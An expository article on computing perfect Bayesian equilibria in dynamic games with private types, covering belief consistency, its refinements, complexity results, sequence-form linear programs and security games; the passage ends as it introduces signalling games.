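# Computing perfect Bayesian Nash equilibria in dynamic games with private types, and when it can be done efficiently

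## Private types, beliefs and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a solution concept in game theory, meaning a standard for what counts as sensible play. It applies to games that unfold over time and in which at least one player knows something the others do not. For example, a pursuer may be chasing an evader without knowing which of two buildings the evader is heading for, or a network operator may be watching a user who could be an employee or an intruder. In these games, a move changes the situation and also gives the other players evidence about the player who made it.

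A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) has two parts: a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs about what the players cannot see. The strategies must be the best available given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies. Some authors call this a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium (PBNE). It is often hard to compute because neither part can be worked out before the other.

### Letting chance draw the types

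*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) argued that an infinite regress had held back the theory of games with private information. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 expects, and so on. If expectations are probability distributions, each further layer is a distribution over the distributions in the layer below. Hardly anyone could solve a game using these objects, although mathematicians could make sense of them.

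Harsanyi solved this problem by adding a chance move at the start of the game, a lottery that fixes each player's private characteristics. Each player sees only their own result, called their *type*. A type can include costs, resources and aims, as well as how much the player knows about the others. Everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, called the *prior*, and each player uses them to calculate the probabilities of the others' types given their own. Since all the players can do this calculation for every type, "what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks" is just another conditional probability, and the regress disappears. This turns a game of *incomplete* information, in which the players do not know the rules, into one of *imperfect* information, in which they know the rules but have not seen every move.

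Types can represent uncertainty about which actions a player can take, as well as about costs. Harsanyi considers a military engagement in which one side does not know how many firearms the other has, and so does not know what the other side can do. The model can treat every action as available to every type and give impossible actions a payoff so low that no player would choose them. This approach assumes that all the players' initial beliefs come from a single distribution known to them all. Harsanyi treated games without such a distribution separately.

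The lottery's effect on play depends on who sees the result. Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information* shows this with two countries. Country A can do nothing, which gives both countries 0, or start a conflict. If A starts one, country B either gives way (4 for A, −4 for B) or escalates. Escalation always gives A −8, but B's payoff depends on the lottery, which determines how badly war would hurt B. Escalation gives B −8 if war would hurt it badly, which has probability p, and −3 otherwise.

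If neither country sees the draw, B expects −8p − 3(1 − p) = −3 − 5p from escalating, and prefers that to the −4 from giving way when p is below 1/5. If only B sees it, B gives way when war would yield −8 and escalates when war would yield −3. A then expects 4p − 8(1 − p) = 12p − 8 from starting a conflict, so starting one is worthwhile when p is above 2/3.

The third version is different, because only A sees the draw, perhaps because A has the better intelligence service. Suppose A plans to start a conflict only when war is costly for B. B can then infer from the conflict that war is costly, and gives way. But if B always gives way, A gets 4 instead of 0 by also starting a conflict when war is cheap for B, so A would not keep to its plan. An action can change what others believe about the actor's type. Game theorists call this effect *signalling*, and any solution concept for these games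 has to account for it.

### Strategies and beliefs on a game tree

A *game tree* shows every way a game can go. It starts from a single point, usually with the chance draw of types, and branches at each move. Each point in the tree represents a *history*, the sequence of moves and chance events so far, and every complete path ends in a payoff for each player. When the player about to move cannot tell several histories apart, those histories form an *information set*, and the player must act the same way at all of them. In the third version above, B has one information set containing two histories: "war is costly and A started a conflict" and "war is cheap and A started a conflict".

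A *strategy* gives the probability of each available action at each of a player's information sets, including those the player never expects to reach. A *belief* gives the probability of each history in an information set. An *assessment* consists of a strategy for every player and a belief at every information set. Any version of PBE is an assessment that meets two conditions.

The first test is *sequential rationality*. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, state it in essentially this form, for the player i who moves at information set h:

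Σ μ(x | h) · Vᵢ(x; βᵢ, β₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ μ(x | h) · Vᵢ(x; β′ᵢ, β₋ᵢ), for every alternative strategy β′ᵢ

The sums run over the histories x in h, and μ(x | h) is the probability the player assigns to x at h. Vᵢ is player i's expected payoff if play continues from x with player i using the first strategy in the brackets and the other players using their strategies β₋ᵢ. So at every information set h in the tree, no change of strategy from h onward may raise the player's expected payoff.

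The second test is *belief consistency*, and its core is Bayes' rule:

μ(x | h) = P(x) / P(h)

P(x) is the probability of reaching history x when chance and all the players behave as described, and P(h) is the sum of P(x) over the histories x in h. A type's posterior probability is its prior probability times the probability that this type would make the observed move, rescaled so that the posteriors of all types add up to 1.

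In the two-country example with p = 0.1, suppose A always starts a conflict when B's losses from war would be high, and does so with probability 0.25 when they would be low. The high-loss history then has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the low-loss history has probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. After seeing a conflict, B believes that its losses would be high with probability 0.1 / 0.325, or about 0.31. Escalating would give B an expected payoff of about −4.5, so B gives way. Under the prior, the expected payoff would have been −3.5, and B would have escalated.

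This is not an equilibrium, even though B's belief is correct and its reply is optimal, because A should always start a conflict if B will give way. If A does so, B's belief drops back to 0.1, B fights, and A would do better not to start a conflict. In one assessment that is an equilibrium, A starts a conflict with probability 4/9 when war is cheap for B, and always when it is costly. B's belief is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, which makes B indifferent between fighting and giving way, so B is willing to randomize. If B gives way with probability 2/3, A expects 4 × 2/3 − 8 × 1/3 = 0 from a conflict, which makes A indifferent about starting one.

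### A threat that no belief can justify

Plain Nash equilibrium asks only that each player's strategy be a best reply to the others' strategies, and it makes the comparison once, at the start of the game. That leaves room for empty threats. A small tree from Gibbons (1992), in a textbook chapter also titled *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, shows the problem. (Gibbons puts the letters on player 1's moves in a different order.) Player 1 can end the game with L, or play M or R. After M or R player 2 chooses L′ or R′, knowing that player 1 did not play L but unable to tell M from R. The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

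| | L′ | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| M | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In (M, L′), player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. In (L, R′), player 1 ends the game immediately because player 2 threatens to answer any other move with R′, which would leave player 1 with 0. The threat doesn't reduce player 2's payoff, since player 2 never has to carry it out.

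Let q be the probability player 2 assigns to M on getting the move. Player 2's expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q from L′ and q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q from R′. L′ is better by exactly 1 for every q, so no belief justifies R′. Requiring player 2 to hold a belief and act optimally on it therefore rules out (L, R′). Player 2 plays L′, and player 1's best response is M. Bayes' rule then sets q to 1, and (M, L′) with that belief is a PBE.

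The older remedy for empty threats, *subgame perfection*, does not rule out (L, R′). It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that starts from a single history and does not cut through an information set. The only subgame in this tree is the whole game, so (L, R′) is subgame perfect. Private types generally cause the same failure, because a player who does not know the others' types never knows exactly which history the game has reached. Manea (2010) points out in *Game Theory* that when the payoffs of a multi-stage game depend on an initial chance move, the only proper subgame is the original game, even if the players see all of each other's actions.

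In Gibbons's tree, L′ is the best choice for every belief, but in other games the best choice can depend on the belief. Magazinnik gives a naval example. Player 1 secretly sends either a small fleet or a big one against player 2's island, and player 2's lookouts can see that ships are coming but not how many. Player 2 wants to resist a small fleet and let a big one land. Player 1 would rather send the big fleet if player 2 resists and the small one if player 2 does not. Whichever fleet player 1 is certain to send, player 2 will expect it and respond in a way that makes the other fleet better for player 1. The game's only perfect Bayesian equilibria are therefore ones in which the players randomize.

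### Beliefs after a move that should not happen

An information set is *on path* if the players reach it with positive probability when they follow the equilibrium strategies, and *off path* otherwise. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs on path but is undefined off path, where every history in the set has probability zero and the rule would require dividing zero by zero. The player who moves at an off-path set still needs a belief, because sequential rationality applies at every information set and the other players' choices may depend on what this player would do.

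Beliefs about events that never occur in equilibrium can greatly affect payoffs. In the two-country example, suppose that only A sees the draw and that war is costly for B with probability 0.9. In one equilibrium, A always starts a conflict, B's belief stays at 0.9, and B gives way, so A gets 4. In another, A never starts a conflict and gets 0, because B would conclude that war must be cheap and would escalate. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows B to draw this conclusion despite the prior of 0.9, because a conflict has probability zero under A's strategy.

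Some theorists want to exclude the stranger beliefs of this kind. The best-known test, the *intuitive criterion*, comes from a game by Cho and Kreps (1987), which Mailath (2023) retells in *Modeling Strategic Behavior*. A customer, surly with probability 0.9 and wimpy with probability 0.1, orders beer or quiche in front of a bully, who wants to fight wimps and run from the surly. Wimps prefer quiche and the surly prefer beer. In one equilibrium both types order quiche, because the bully would take a beer drinker for a wimp and fight. The wimp gets 0 in this equilibrium and could get at most −1 from beer, whatever the bully did. The surly customer gets −1 and could get 0 from beer. Only the surly customer has a reason to order beer, so the bully ought to run from a beer drinker. The surly customer would then switch to beer, which rules out this equilibrium. The intuitive criterion generalizes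 this argument, and an author may choose whether to require it in addition to PBE.

### How strict the consistency test should be

The definitions of PBE agree on sequential rationality and on Bayes' rule along the path. They part ways over beliefs off path.

The most permissive version, *weak PBE*, does not restrict beliefs off the equilibrium path. This is too permissive for most purposes, because a weak PBE need not even be subgame perfect. Gibbons gives a three-player example. Player 1 either ends the game or lets the other two play on. If the game goes on, player 2 picks L or R, and player 3 picks L′ or R′ without seeing player 2's choice. The only Nash equilibrium of this subgame is (L, R′). But weak PBE also allows an assessment in which player 1 ends the game, player 2's strategy is L, and player 3 plans L′ in the belief that player 2 has chosen R. Player 3's belief contradicts player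 2's strategy, but weak PBE allows it because play never reaches player 3.

Gibbons fixes the problem in this example by requiring beliefs off the equilibrium path, too, to follow from Bayes' rule and the equilibrium strategies "where possible". Player 1's unexpected move gives player 3 no information about player 2's move, and player 2's strategy is L, so player 3 must believe that player 2 played L. Most readers will encounter this "where possible" wording, but it is vague. González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez (2010), in *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, argue that in some games it is not clear what "whenever possible" means.

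Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, defined perfect Bayesian equilibrium precisely for multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. In these games, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, chance draws each player's type independently from a finite set, and everyone then sees every action, though players may move simultaneously. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, summarizes the conditions on beliefs. Beliefs about different players' types stay independent of each other. Given the earlier public history, each update to the belief about a player's type depends only on that player's latest action, so an unexpected move by player 2 cannot change anyone's belief about player 3. Players also use Bayes' rule to update from one stage to the next whenever possible, even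 after a surprise. Suppose player 1 does something in round three that no type was supposed to do. The others may then adopt any belief about player 1, such as a probability of 0.6 for one of two types, but in round four they must update from 0.6 rather than choose a new starting belief.

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced *sequential equilibrium*, which is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium and predates it. Suppose every player "trembles", so that each action has positive probability at each information set. Players then reach every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. An assessment is *consistent* if its strategies and beliefs are together the limit of such strategies and beliefs as the trembles shrink to zero. It is a sequential equilibrium if it is also sequentially rational.

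A calculation in Mailath shows how much this restricts beliefs. Player 1 is supposed to end the game but trembles to U with probability η and to D with probability ζ. Player 2 cannot tell U from D, and takes an unexpected action with probability α. Player 3 sees what player 2 did but not what player 1 did. Player 2's belief in U is η/(η + ζ), which can approach any value between 0 and 1, depending on how fast η shrinks compared with ζ. After player 2's unexpected action, player 3's belief in U is ηα/(ηα + ζα). The α cancels, so player 3 must hold the same belief about U and D as player 2, whatever player 2 does. Player 2's action cannot reveal something player 2 does not know, a principle theorists call "no signalling what you don't know".

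Kreps and Wilson proved that every game with finitely many players, types and moves has a sequential equilibrium. Every sequential equilibrium also meets the looser conditions of PBE, so every such game has a PBE. But a PBE need not be a sequential equilibrium, since Battigalli (1996) showed that assessments can be reasonable in Fudenberg and Tirole's general sense and still violate Kreps and Wilson's consistency.

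Sequential equilibrium is hard to apply to complicated games because finding a suitable sequence of trembles is laborious, and Watson reports that applied researchers rarely attempt it. The definition also covers only finite games, which excludes any model where a player picks a price or a direction from a continuum. It also treats trembles as independent of one another, which is not obviously right. In an example from Merotto and Wolitzky, firms A, B and C each decide whether to invest, and a firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2. A and B move simultaneously, and C sees only B's choice. In equilibrium all three invest. If C sees that B did not invest, sequential equilibrium requires C to remain certain that A invested, and so to invest too. But C might reasonably suspect that a shock affected both A and B. Merotto and Wolitzky propose a definition that allows this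 belief while still ruling out the contradictory beliefs that weak PBE permits.

Their definition is one of several meant to work outside Fudenberg and Tirole's class. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2010) bases another on an ordering of histories by plausibility. Watson's own definition, *plain consistency*, extends to infinite games and responds to a flaw in weak PBE. To illustrate the flaw, suppose chance sets a state to 0 or 1 with equal odds. Player 1, who does not see the state, chooses a test, and player 2 sees the test and its result. Player 2 then takes action 0 or action 1. Action 0 gives player 2 a payoff of 0, while action 1 gives a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 wants player 2 to take action 1 in either state. The best test for player 1 reports 1 always in state 1 and half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, player 2's belief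 in state 1 is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which makes player 2 just willing to take action 1.

Yet there is a weak PBE in which player 1 chooses a test that reveals the state completely. Player 1 does not switch to the other test because, if it reported 1, player 2 would be certain that the state is 0. Player 2 would then be treating player 1's choice as evidence about a state that player 1 has never seen. Plain consistency rules this out by splitting a belief into components, such as the chance draw and player 1's choice. If the components were independent and only one of them has taken an unexpected value, the player must keep applying Bayes' rule to the other. Player 2's belief must therefore be 2/3, and player 1 picks the favourable test in every equilibrium that satisfies plain consistency.

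Gibbons noted in the textbook that "different authors have used different definitions" of PBE, and this is largely still true. Watson finds articles that name PBE as their solution concept and never define it. The choice of definition changes what a program must compute. A program for weak PBE may assign any off-path beliefs that make the planned replies optimal, so in Watson's example it could correctly return the fully revealing test, which plain PBE rules out. A program for sequential equilibrium must also ensure that a single sequence of trembles produces all the beliefs. Mailath states that weak PBE and sequential equilibrium coincide in the simplest case, a finite game where one informed player moves once and one uninformed player replies once. In games with more rounds or more players, a claim to have computed "a PBE" is ambiguous unless the author specifies which conditions the beliefs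 satisfy.

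## Why the computation is hard, and which finite games are easy

Kreps and Wilson's existence theorem guarantees that every finite game has a PBE, but three obstacles make one hard to find. Strategies and beliefs determine each other, so there is no obvious place to start. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of stages. And when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, even a plain Nash equilibrium is hard to compute. This last obstacle does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where linear programming can find a PBE in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

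### Nowhere to start, and too many histories

When players see every move, *backward induction* finds an equilibrium quickly. It picks the best action at each final decision, replaces that decision with the resulting payoffs, and works back to the start. Private types break this procedure at its first step. In the two-country example, B moves last, and B's best reply depends on how likely it is that war would be costly. That probability depends on A's strategy, which backward induction computes only later. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, note that backward induction works again when the common beliefs do not depend on the players' strategies, but signalling makes them depend on those strategies.

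Guessing the beliefs and then correcting them is also unreliable. In the naval example, each time player 2's belief is corrected to match player 1's choice of fleet, player 1 does better to switch, so the guesses cycle and never reach the randomized equilibrium.

The number of histories is a separate problem. Suppose two players move simultaneously at every stage, each choosing between two actions, and both see the result. Each stage has four possible outcomes, so ten stages produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, public histories. The number of complete plans, which specify an action at every information set, grows much faster. In a three-stage game, a player with one type has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 information sets and therefore 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, plans. The *normal form*, a table with a row for each of one player's plans and a column for each of the other's, would have about 4.4 trillion cells,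 although the game tree has only 64 endings.

### Why general-sum games are hard

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input size n, meaning that it grows like n² or n³, for example, rather than 2ⁿ. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. The complexity class *PPAD* describes how hard this problem is.

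PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated efficiently into the following task. In a finite network of one-way streets, each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. A traveller starts at a junction with a street out but none in. The route can never loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find an end other than the starting point. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction, but the number of junctions can be exponential in the program's length, so following the route may take exponentially long.

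The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows a path of this kind, which puts the Nash problem in PPAD. In 2006 Chen and Deng, and Daskalakis and colleagues, proved that the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which means that every problem in PPAD translates into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibrium would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

PPAD-hardness differs from *NP-hardness*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. Such an assignment may not exist, whereas a Nash equilibrium always does, so finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard. Finding a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard even with two players.

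The hardness carries over to PBE because a one-shot game can be written as a small dynamic game. Each player has a single type, player 1 moves first, and player 2 moves without seeing player 1's move. Each player has one information set, and play always reaches both, so player 2's belief must equal player 1's mixed strategy, and sequential rationality requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other. The PBEs of this tree are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the one-shot game, so finding a PBE is PPAD-hard. The choice of PBE definition doesn't matter here, since the definitions differ only off path.

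With three or more players, every equilibrium of a game may involve irrational probabilities, even if all the payoffs are whole numbers. A computer can then only approximate an equilibrium, in one of two senses. In an *almost* equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. In a *near* equilibrium, every probability is close to its value in some exact equilibrium. An almost equilibrium is not always a near one. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a profile can pass the test for a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium with trembles as small as 1/2^(2ⁿ), where n grows with the game, and still be a fixed distance from every exact one. This can happen even in three-player games where everyone receives the same payoff.

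*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014) settled how hard both kinds of approximation are for refined equilibria of game trees with three or more players. Finding an assessment near a sequential equilibrium, beliefs included, is complete for *FIXPₐ*. The standard problem in this class is to find a point near a fixed point of a continuous function built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. Finding an almost equilibrium is PPAD-complete for several refinements, including subgame perfection. Both results match those for plain Nash equilibrium in one-shot games. Since every sequential equilibrium is a PBE, finding an assessment near a PBE is no harder than finding strategies near a Nash equilibrium of a three-player one-shot game.

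A looser approximation can be quick to compute. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for one-shot two-player games in which each type has two actions. With normalized payoffs, it finds strategies where no type can gain more than 0.191 by changing its action, even if types are correlated. The algorithm treats each type as a separate player who interacts only with the other side's types. But 0.191 is a large error for most purposes, and the guarantee does not cover types with probability zero.

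### How the sequence form removes the products

In a zero-sum game, a player who minimizes the opponent's payoff also maximizes their own. This turns the search for an equilibrium into an optimization problem, but the obvious formulation is not linear. The probability of reaching an ending is the product of the chance probabilities and both players' action probabilities along the path. If a player moves more than once on a path, the expected payoff contains products of that player's own action probabilities.

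*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a one-player tree that shows both the difficulty and its solution. The player chooses Out, with payoff 1, or In. After In, the player chooses G, with payoff 1, or B, with payoff 0. If p is the probability of In and q is the probability of B after In, the expected payoff is 1 − pq.

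The *sequence form* replaces p and q with a *realization weight* for each sequence of the player's own actions. The weight is the product of that player's probabilities along the sequence:

x(In) = p, x(In, B) = pq, x(In, G) = p(1 − q)

The weights have to satisfy two linear equations:

x(Out) + x(In) = 1 and x(In, G) + x(In, B) = x(In)

The payoff is now x(Out) + x(In, G), which contains no products. Dividing one weight by another recovers the original probabilities, for example q = x(In, B) / x(In).

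With two players, let x and y be the lists of their weights. Player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where each entry of the matrix A adds up the payoffs at the endings that a given pair of sequences leads to, multiplied by the chance probabilities. The prior over types enters through these chance probabilities, and each type simply has its own information sets. For a fixed y, player 1's best reply solves a linear program:

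maximize xᵀAy subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0

The equations Ex = e are the flow conditions illustrated above. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimize eᵀv subject to Eᵀv ≥ Ay, with one entry of v for each equation in Ex = e. Player 2 wants this value to be as low as possible, so y can become an unknown too:

minimize eᵀv subject to Eᵀv ≥ Ay, Fy = f, y ≥ 0

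The equation Fy = f gives player 2's flow conditions. No two unknowns are multiplied together, so this is a linear program, and solving it and its dual gives both players' equilibrium strategies. Beliefs do not appear in the program, which removes the circularity, and they can be computed afterwards from the strategies.

In the three-stage game above, the sequence form gives each player 43 realization weights instead of 2.1 million plans. More generally, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman note in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (2000) that the sequence form's size is proportional to that of the game tree. The method requires *perfect recall*, meaning that players remember their own past actions and what they knew when they took them. Otherwise two histories in the same information set could have different weights. Without perfect recall, finding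 an optimal strategy is NP-hard even for a single player.

Romanovskii had the basic idea in 1962. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it independently and published the linear program for zero-sum games in 1994. Their 1996 paper, *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, extended the approach to general-sum games, where the two players' best-reply conditions no longer combine into one linear program. Lemke's algorithm, which solves these conditions, can take exponentially many steps. The zero-sum version was practical enough for Billings and colleagues to use in 2003 on simplified forms of two-player Texas Hold'em poker with roughly ten million positions each.

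### From a Nash equilibrium to a PBE

The linear program finds a Nash equilibrium, which may include senseless moves off the equilibrium path. *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) illustrates this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck of cards. Player 1 can end the game or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. The game theory program Gambit, using the linear program, returned an equilibrium in which player 1 ends the game and player 2 would guess that the card is the ace. This guess doesn't reduce player 2's payoff, because player 1 never makes the offer.

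Weak PBE would allow this guess, since player 2 could respond to the unexpected offer by believing that the ace is on top. Sequential equilibrium rules it out because player 1 has not seen the card and cannot signal anything about it, so player 2 must still give the ace a probability of 1/52.

The linear program can also leave a player's behaviour undefined. If a player's own strategy gives a sequence a weight of zero, the probabilities of the actions that follow are 0/0.

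*Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) solves both problems by requiring every sequence of k actions to have weight at least εᵏ, where ε is a small positive number. Players then reach every information set that chance allows, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of this modified game and lets ε shrink to zero. It must take the limit of the probabilities, not of the weights. In the In–Out tree, for example, x(In) could be ε and x(In, B) could be ε². Both weights shrink to zero, but the probability of B after In is their ratio, ε, so in the limit the player chooses B with probability 0 and G with probability 1.

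The limit is a *quasi-perfect equilibrium* (van Damme), in which players allow for small future mistakes by others but not by themselves. Together with the beliefs from the same limit, every quasi-perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium and therefore a PBE, including under Bonanno's definition. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) uses Bonanno's definition because it is in principle easier for an algorithm to verify than Kreps and Wilson's.

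Miltersen and Sørensen prove that this takes polynomial time for zero-sum games. Below a certain value of ε, the same set of variables stays positive in the optimal solution, so one can solve the program at that value and work out the limit exactly. But the value is extremely small. With only ten equations and coefficients no larger than 10, their formula gives ε = 5 × 10⁻³³. In practice, they therefore recommend keeping ε as a symbol while running the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. This can take exponential time in the worst case, but an early implementation solved a three-card poker game with 91 positions in 6 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for Gambit's general method for sequential equilibria.

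### Proper equilibria

Myerson's *proper equilibrium* also requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one choice is worse than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's as ε shrinks to zero. This idea has two versions for game trees, and papers from 2026 settle the complexity of both.

*Normal-form* properness ranks complete plans. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), which extends results from a 2025 manuscript, proves that finding such an equilibrium of a game tree is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXPₐ-complete with three or more, again the same as for plain Nash equilibrium. The difficulty was that a tree can have exponentially many plans to rank. For example, d separate yes-or-no choices give 2ᵈ plans. In that case it is enough to sort the d choices by how much payoff a mistake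 would lose, smallest loss first, and give the mistakes probabilities of δ, δ², δ³ and so on, for a small δ. Some distribution over all 2ᵈ plans produces these probabilities and ranks the plans correctly, and the algorithm never has to write it down. Every normal-form proper equilibrium gives a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree, and therefore a PBE.

*Extensive-form* properness ranks the actions at each information set separately, holding the player's own later behaviour fixed. Ganzfried gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. In the In–Out tree, a player who might slip and choose B later does slightly worse by choosing In, so extensive-form properness requires Out. Normal-form properness also allows In followed by G. Both strategies are PBEs, because choosing In does not lower the player's payoff if the player is certain to choose G afterwards. Extensive-form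 properness implies sequential equilibrium, and so PBE, as long as the chance probabilities leave every information set reachable. A modeller can ensure this by leaving out types with probability zero.

All the concepts below have polynomial-time algorithms for two-player zero-sum trees with perfect recall, but some of them do not imply PBE.

| Concept | What it requires beyond Nash equilibrium | Algorithm | Implies PBE? |
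|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nothing | 1994 | No |
| Normal-form perfect | Robustness to small mistakes in choosing a whole plan | 2006 | No |
| Sequential | Optimal play everywhere, with beliefs from vanishing trembles | 2006 | Yes |
| Quasi-perfect | Allowance for others' future mistakes | 2006 | Yes |
| Normal-form proper | Costlier plans are much rarer mistakes | 2008 | Yes |
| Extensive-form perfect | Allowance for everyone's future mistakes, including one's own | 2017 | Yes, if chance can reach every information set |
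| Extensive-form proper | Costlier actions are much rarer mistakes | 2026 | Yes, on the same condition |

### A polynomial in an exponential

These running times are polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree can grow exponentially with the horizon. Li and colleagues write out the linear program for a zero-sum game in which both players have private types. Chance draws the types independently at the start. At each of T stages, the players choose actions simultaneously and then see each other's choices. The stage payoff depends on both types and both actions. Each player needs a realization weight for every combination of own type, public history and next action. With two types and two actions per player, each player needs about 1.4 million weights for ten stages and about 1.5 trillion for twenty.

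They also show that a player can act optimally without a table covering every history. The player only needs to track the stage, the probabilities that the player's past actions imply for the player's own type, and one number for each type the opponent might have. This number, called regret, compares the payoff so far with the total the player should expect against that type. The tracked information does not grow with time, and the player can update it without knowing the opponent's strategy. The resulting strategies guarantee the value of the game but are not necessarily a PBE, because a Nash equilibrium can still prescribe bad play after an opponent's mistake. Other ways to handle large games include iterative methods such as regret minimization and methods that split the problem by time.

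### One-shot security games with attacker types

Even a single stage can be hard if one player has very many actions and the game is not zero-sum. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) considers a defender who has r identical resources, such as patrols, and chooses r targets to protect. At the same time, an attacker with a private type chooses one target to attack. Protecting the attacked target never hurts the defender and never helps the attacker, but the two may value the targets differently. Conitzer asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which every type's strategy is a best reply. In a one-shot game where every type has positive probability, this is the same as a PBE.

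With 100 targets and 10 resources, the defender has about 17 trillion sets of targets to choose from. But only the probability of protecting each target affects the payoffs, so 100 numbers can describe the defender's strategy. As long as these probabilities add up to 10 and none exceeds 1, the defender can produce them by randomizing over sets. However, the game is general-sum, so the linear program for zero-sum games does not apply.

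Most real security applications avoid Nash equilibrium and use a *Stackelberg* model. The defender commits to a randomized strategy, and the attacker observes it and responds. Commitment can be valuable, as a small game in Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, shows. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

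If the players move simultaneously, a is always better than b for the row player, so the only Nash equilibrium is (a, c) and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the column player is indifferent between c and d. By convention, the column player breaks the tie in the row player's favour by choosing d, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 2.5.

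The Stackelberg model suits attackers who can watch patrols for weeks before acting. Nash equilibrium fits better when they cannot observe the defender's strategy, for example because the officers are undercover. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the choice between the two models often does not matter to the defender. Every optimal Stackelberg strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium if there is only one attacker type, the attacker strikes one target, and the defender can always leave out part of a patrol route. With several attacker types, the two solutions generally differ.

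In an ordinary two-player game given as a table, one can find an optimal Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. In security games with attacker types, the Stackelberg strategy seems to be the harder one to compute. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, prove that finding an optimal one is NP-hard, even if each type attacks only one target. Their proof turns a logical formula into a security game. Each variable and its negation become a pair of targets, and the defender has enough resources to cover half of the targets. Some attacker types punish the defender heavily for putting any protection on both targets in a pair, and others for protecting every target in a clause of the formula. The defender can reach a certain payoff only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

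For Nash equilibrium, the same paper gives an algorithm that starts with a defender who has no resources. Each attacker type attacks its favourite target, which is an equilibrium because the defender cannot respond. The algorithm then gradually increases the defender's resources, keeping the players in equilibrium throughout. As protection makes a target less attractive, some types become indifferent between targets. The algorithm reassigns their attacks by solving network-flow problems, which involve finding the cheapest or largest flow through connected pipes.

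Each step of the algorithm takes polynomial time, but the paper proves only an exponential limit on the number of steps. For ten types and ten targets, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. In tests on randomly generated games with equal numbers of types and targets, the number of steps grew only about linearly. The paper neither identifies a family of games that makes the algorithm slow nor proves that none exists.

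Having several equilibria may not be a problem for the defender. *Catcher-Evader Games* states a theorem that the Nash equilibria of all these games are *interchangeable*, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker. In a later note, Conitzer says only that this appears to hold in generic games, those without coincidental ties in the payoffs, and cites a 2026 manuscript by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. In 2015, Conitzer first wrote up, for a research programme, the question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and still listed it as open in October 2026. No solution seems to have appeared since.

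## A chase in which one evader may be a decoy

The games with private types that are easiest to solve by hand are *signalling games*, in which the informed player moves once and the other player replies once. Chance draws the type of the informed player, the *sender*, who sees it and chooses an action, called the *signal*. The *receiver* sees the signal but not the type, and then chooses a reply. The signal can be, for example, a message, a flight path or a university degree.

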